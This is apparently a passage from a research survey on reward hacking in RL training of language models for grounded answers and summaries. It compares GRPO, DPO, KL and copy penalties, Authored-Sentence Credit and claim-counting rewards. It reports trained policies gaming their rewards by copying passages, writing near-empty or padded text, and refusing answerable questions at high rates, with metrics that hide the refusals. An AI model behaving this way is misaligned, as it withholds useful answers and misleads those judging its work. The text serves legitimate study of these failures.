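| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
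| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO, with no defence against overoptimisation, brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers became much less useful. The copied share nearly doubled, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6. By the end, 81.0% of the answers contained no authored sentences.

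Llama-3.1-8B exploited the same reward in a different way. Its copied share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers shrank to about eight words. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made" and "A song was released", which are similar to "A council held a vote". The reward reached 99.8, while exact match dropped from 35.2 to 0.5. Each model had only one run, so the difference could be partly due to chance, but the runs show that the same reward can lead to either copying or near-empty text.

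**The KL penalty.** A penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 prevented the worst of the collapse and kept copying at its original level on ASQA, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. The effect was larger on ELI5, a held-out collection where answers must draw less directly on the passages. Refusals there rose from 4.3% to 45.9% of questions for Qwen3.5-9B and from 7.0% to 75.7% for Qwen3.5-4B. The Llama models copied more but did not refuse more often. For the smaller one, the average copied share across the five collections rose from 40.3% to 49.4%.

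Pham and colleagues tested only this one penalty strength. A stronger penalty shrinks both the improvement and the exploit, but another strength might still balance them better. Finding out would require a sweep like the one Roit and colleagues ran on XSum.

The **copy penalty**, the most direct defence, subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. For each model, the researchers set λ to the gap s_c − s_a in its own answers to the training questions, so that copied sentences would on average score no higher than authored ones. With λ at only 0.071, Qwen3.5-9B's copying fell to 11.8%, but it refused 64.5% of the questions.

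A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" copies nothing from the passages. The checker must also have classified most refusals as supported, because the average reward could not otherwise have reached 92.0. Many of the refusals were wrong, since an automatic judge found at least a partial answer in the passages for 47.2% of the questions that copy-penalised policies refused, across all models and collections. The Llama models refused less often but wrote shorter answers, and the larger model's answers fell from 24 words to 14 on ASQA.

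**Preference pairs.** DPO avoided the refusals but increased copying to 53.4%. To remove the direct incentive to copy, the researchers selected pairs whose copied shares differed by at most 0.02 and whose lengths differed by at most one sentence. Copying still rose to 44.9%. It may have risen because the checker gives higher scores to wording close to the passages, and two answers with equal shares of five-word copying can still differ in how closely they follow the source. Matching the pairs also reduced the gain in reward to 3.3 points, less than half the gain from unmatched pairs.

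### Credit only for authored sentences

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, regardless of what its sentence contributed. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported sentences that are not copied and one unsupported sentence. The first scores 1 and the second 2/3, so training favours the copied sentence over the two good sentences in the second answer.

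Pham and colleagues measured how common this is in answers from the untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones more likely. The figure for authored sentences that were supported and not vacuous was 75.5%, only slightly higher than for copied sentences.

Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately:

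1. The copy test gives a sentence zero credit if at least half of its words are copied.
2. The vacuity test runs the checker with the question as the premise. If the probability of support is at least 0.5, the sentence gets zero credit.
3. The support test runs the checker with the passages as the premise. The sentence receives the graded credit described earlier, with a threshold of 0.5.
4. The method pools the sentences of all eight answers sampled for the question and standardises their credits, as GRPO does with the rewards of whole answers. The result is each sentence's advantage, which applies to all its tokens.

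This example uses the Marden article as the passage and "Why is Marden's pool closing?" as the question. The probabilities below are invented, and the pool of sentences contains only these six.

| Sentence | Probability of support | Outcome | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cited a repair bill of £2 million and a halving of visitor numbers since 2019. | 0.99 | Copied | 0 | −0.84 |
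| Marden's pool is closing. | 0.99 | Vacuous | 0 | −0.84 |
| The pool opened in 1974. | 0.05 | Unsupported | 0 | −0.84 |
| Few people swim there now. | 0.60 | Passes | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Visits have halved since 2019. | 0.90 | Passes | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| The council said repairs would cost £2 million. | 0.99 | Passes | 0.99 | 1.54 |

A sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in the pool, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence earns credit. Deleting an unsupported sentence also no longer raises the score of the rest of the answer, as it would if the reward were the share of sentences that pass.

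ASC weakens but doesn't remove the incentive to leave things out. "Few people swim there now" passes all three tests, but training still makes it less likely because its credit is below the mean. A policy can also still gain by being vague. "Repairs would be expensive" adds information beyond the question, so it passes the vacuity test, and the checker may give it a higher score than a sentence with an exact figure.

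When Qwen3.5-9B was trained without the copy test, its average copied share was 33.3%, compared with 22.2% with the full method and 28.1% before training. Removing the vacuity test raised the share of authored sentences that the passages did not support from 3.7% to 7.5% on one of the held-out collections. Comparing whole answers instead of sentences produced slightly more supported authored sentences per answer, but a higher error rate on four of the five collections.

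### Held-out checkers and human annotators

The next table gives averages over the five collections for Qwen3.5-9B. The sentence reward compares sentences as ASC does, but gives each supported sentence a credit of 1 and omits the copy and vacuity tests.

| Training | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
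| None | 4.65 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.92 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.92 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.09 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.87 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

The copy penalty has the lowest error rate only because the policy hardly answers. ASC is the only method here that lowers the error rate and also increases the amount of supported text the model writes itself. It did both in all 20 combinations of model and collection, with a median fall of 38% in the error rate and a median rise of 46% in supported sentences the model wrote itself.

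A Gemma model, which is from a different family than the training checker, judged the errors. The count of supported sentences comes from a smaller MiniCheck model, which is more likely than Gemma to share the training checker's mistakes. AlignScore, a third checker, also scored ASC's authored sentences as better supported than the untrained model's in 19 of the 20 combinations.

Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences after training, but the improvement was smaller than with the Gemma judge. They read one authored sentence per answer from Llama-3.1-8B on 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing which method had produced it. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after ASC, a fall of about a quarter. With the Gemma judge, the rate for the same model on ELI5 fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%, though on a different sample of sentences.

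Whole answers did not clearly improve. Two language-model judges rated ASC's answers about as good as the untrained model's, giving ASC win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, none of the other methods beat the untrained model according to either judge.

ASC's lead over the other methods also depends on the limits set for copying, empty answers and refusals. Pham and colleagues excluded a method from the comparison wherever any of these rose more than 3 percentage points above the untrained model's level, or its answers were less than 85% as long as the untrained model's. Under this rule, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a limit of 10 points instead of 3, it had the lowest error rate in 8.

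The method also handles unanswerable questions poorly, because it rewards supported sentences and never rewards declining to answer. ASC usually answered questions that the untrained model had rightly refused, and its answers had a win rate of only 32.3% with the Gemma judge. The copy test cannot detect close paraphrases, although ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 combinations. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each rival method had a single training run.

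### Copying in summaries

Denying all credit for copied sentences would be too strict for many summaries. A summary of a court ruling or a clinical trial may need the source's exact words, and rewording them could introduce an error. The CNN/Daily Mail labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' study often preferred an article's first three sentences to a trained policy's summary. Pham and colleagues accept that the ordinary reward suits applications where readers want verbatim quotation. Their test still allows short quotations, because a sentence fails only when runs of copied text make up half of it.

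On XSum, the copy test would probably change very little. The copied runs in the RLEF summaries averaged only 1.3 words, so few summaries would contain enough five-word runs to fail. Comparing sentences would make no difference either, because each summary is a single sentence. The test would have been more useful in AgreeSum, where the entailment reward greatly increased the share of long word sequences copied from the articles.

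A milder rule would penalise a summariser only for copying more than its anchor does. Nobody seems to have trained a summariser this way. Experience with the copy penalty suggests that this rule would need to be combined with a reward for content, because the policy might otherwise avoid the penalty by writing near-empty summaries.

The vacuity test doesn't transfer easily either, because a summary doesn't answer a particular question. With an empty premise, "A council held a vote" would pass, because the premise doesn't entail it. If the premise were the article's headline, any sentence that only states the main news would get no credit. ASC also gives a minor detail as much credit as the central event. In question answering, Qwen3.5-9B's answers grew from 97 to 109 words on average under ASC. A summariser with a length limit would have to choose between details, and ASC wouldn't reward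 it more for choosing the important ones.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, tried a reward closer to informativeness. In early experiments, they rewarded a model only for giving the correct short answer to a question about a passage. The model tended to copy spans from the passage and lost its ability to write long answers. They then had the model write a long answer followed by a short one, and added a reward for the long answer. To compute this reward, they replaced the passage with the long answer and asked the model the question again, giving 1 if it still answered correctly and 0 otherwise.

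This reward would separate two summaries that an entailment classifier scores alike. A model could work out when the Marden pool will close from the informative summary but not from the near-empty one. Training a summariser this way would require several questions per article, and the summariser would have to write without seeing them, since otherwise it could include only the facts needed to answer them. The reward also wouldn't prevent copying, because a model could answer every question from a copied article. Si and colleagues report that their method improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's average score on 11 tasks by 22.6%. The tasks include XSum, but they also include many short-answer tests, so the average is weak evidence about summaries.

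### Adding detail and relevance to precision

Another way to pay for content is to count claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer open-ended questions with no source text. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. If an answer has *T* claims and *F* of them are supported, its reward is

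F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers it to the starting model's answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported, but the extra 1 in the denominator means it also rewards making more claims. If every claim is supported, the term is 0.50 for an answer with one claim, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

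The researchers trained a separate policy for each combination of terms. The table gives averages over six test collections. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
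| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The precision reward made answers less relevant. It did not make them less detailed, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse because the policy was adding true general statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model from one early run called him an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

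Adding the relevance term raised the win rate back above 50%, with precision only 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. In their main model, Chen and colleagues gave the detail term no weight. When they gave it a weight of 0.1, irrelevant material returned despite the relevance term.

The evaluation used different models from those in the reward to check claims and compare answers, so it was partly held out, but it involved no human readers. In summarisation, the relevance term would correspond to asking a judge whether a summary is better than the anchor's. That could discourage near-empty summaries, but the judge might have its own biases, such as the preference for longer summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' reward model.

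### A reproduction with a smaller training budget

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this method and four others that train language models to make fewer false statements. It tests each method in its original setting, then trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one and compares the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts for long answers.

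By the standard measures, no method significantly improved on the untrained model on any of the four sets. When the researchers also discarded claims irrelevant to the prompt, two gains became significant, both on biographies. One was in the precision of FAITH, whose answers had shrunk to about one word and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. The other was a small gain in F1, which here combines precision with the number of supported claims. The method of Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.325 to 0.342.

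This is weak evidence against the published gains of Chen and colleagues, because the reproduction gave their method much less training. It ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and it trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the policy had barely begun to optimise it. In the test that followed the original setting, biography precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas the original paper reports a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. Amatya and colleagues say that their result applies to a tenth of the training budget, not to the method as published.

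The choice of evidence also affects the results. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers. Chen and colleagues' method then scored significantly higher than the untrained model.

The reproduction shows more clearly which answers the reward favours. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term and zero on the relevance term, which adds at most 0.1. A relevant answer with 14 supported claims out of 20 would score only 0.77 in total, even with the relevance bonus.

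The reproduced policy's biographies received a higher reward the more true but irrelevant claims they contained. At least one such claim appeared in 36% of these biographies, compared with up to 46% for other methods that wrote long answers, so there is no sign that this reward had made padding more common after 400 steps. The full-length runs of Chen and colleagues are better evidence that a policy learns to pad.

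Declining to answer was a more obvious exploit in KnowRL, a method for short questions. Its correctness reward is 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An answer with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of 3*p* − 1, so declining gets a higher reward whenever *p* is below 2/3. In four of the five training runs that Amatya and colleagues report, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. In the fifth, which followed the paper's full recipe, including an initial supervised stage, the model declined almost none.

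The model that KnowRL's developers released shows how a metric can hide this behaviour. On a set of 500 questions, it declined 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from, and gave two correct answers instead of nine. Its accuracy was still higher, at 5.71% against 2.00%, because this measure leaves out declined questions.

Summarisation avoids some of these problems because claims are checked only against the source. A classifier should reject general facts about garden designers if the article doesn't contain them. But it should accept minor details that the article does contain, so rewarding the number of supported claims could still fill a summary with trivia.
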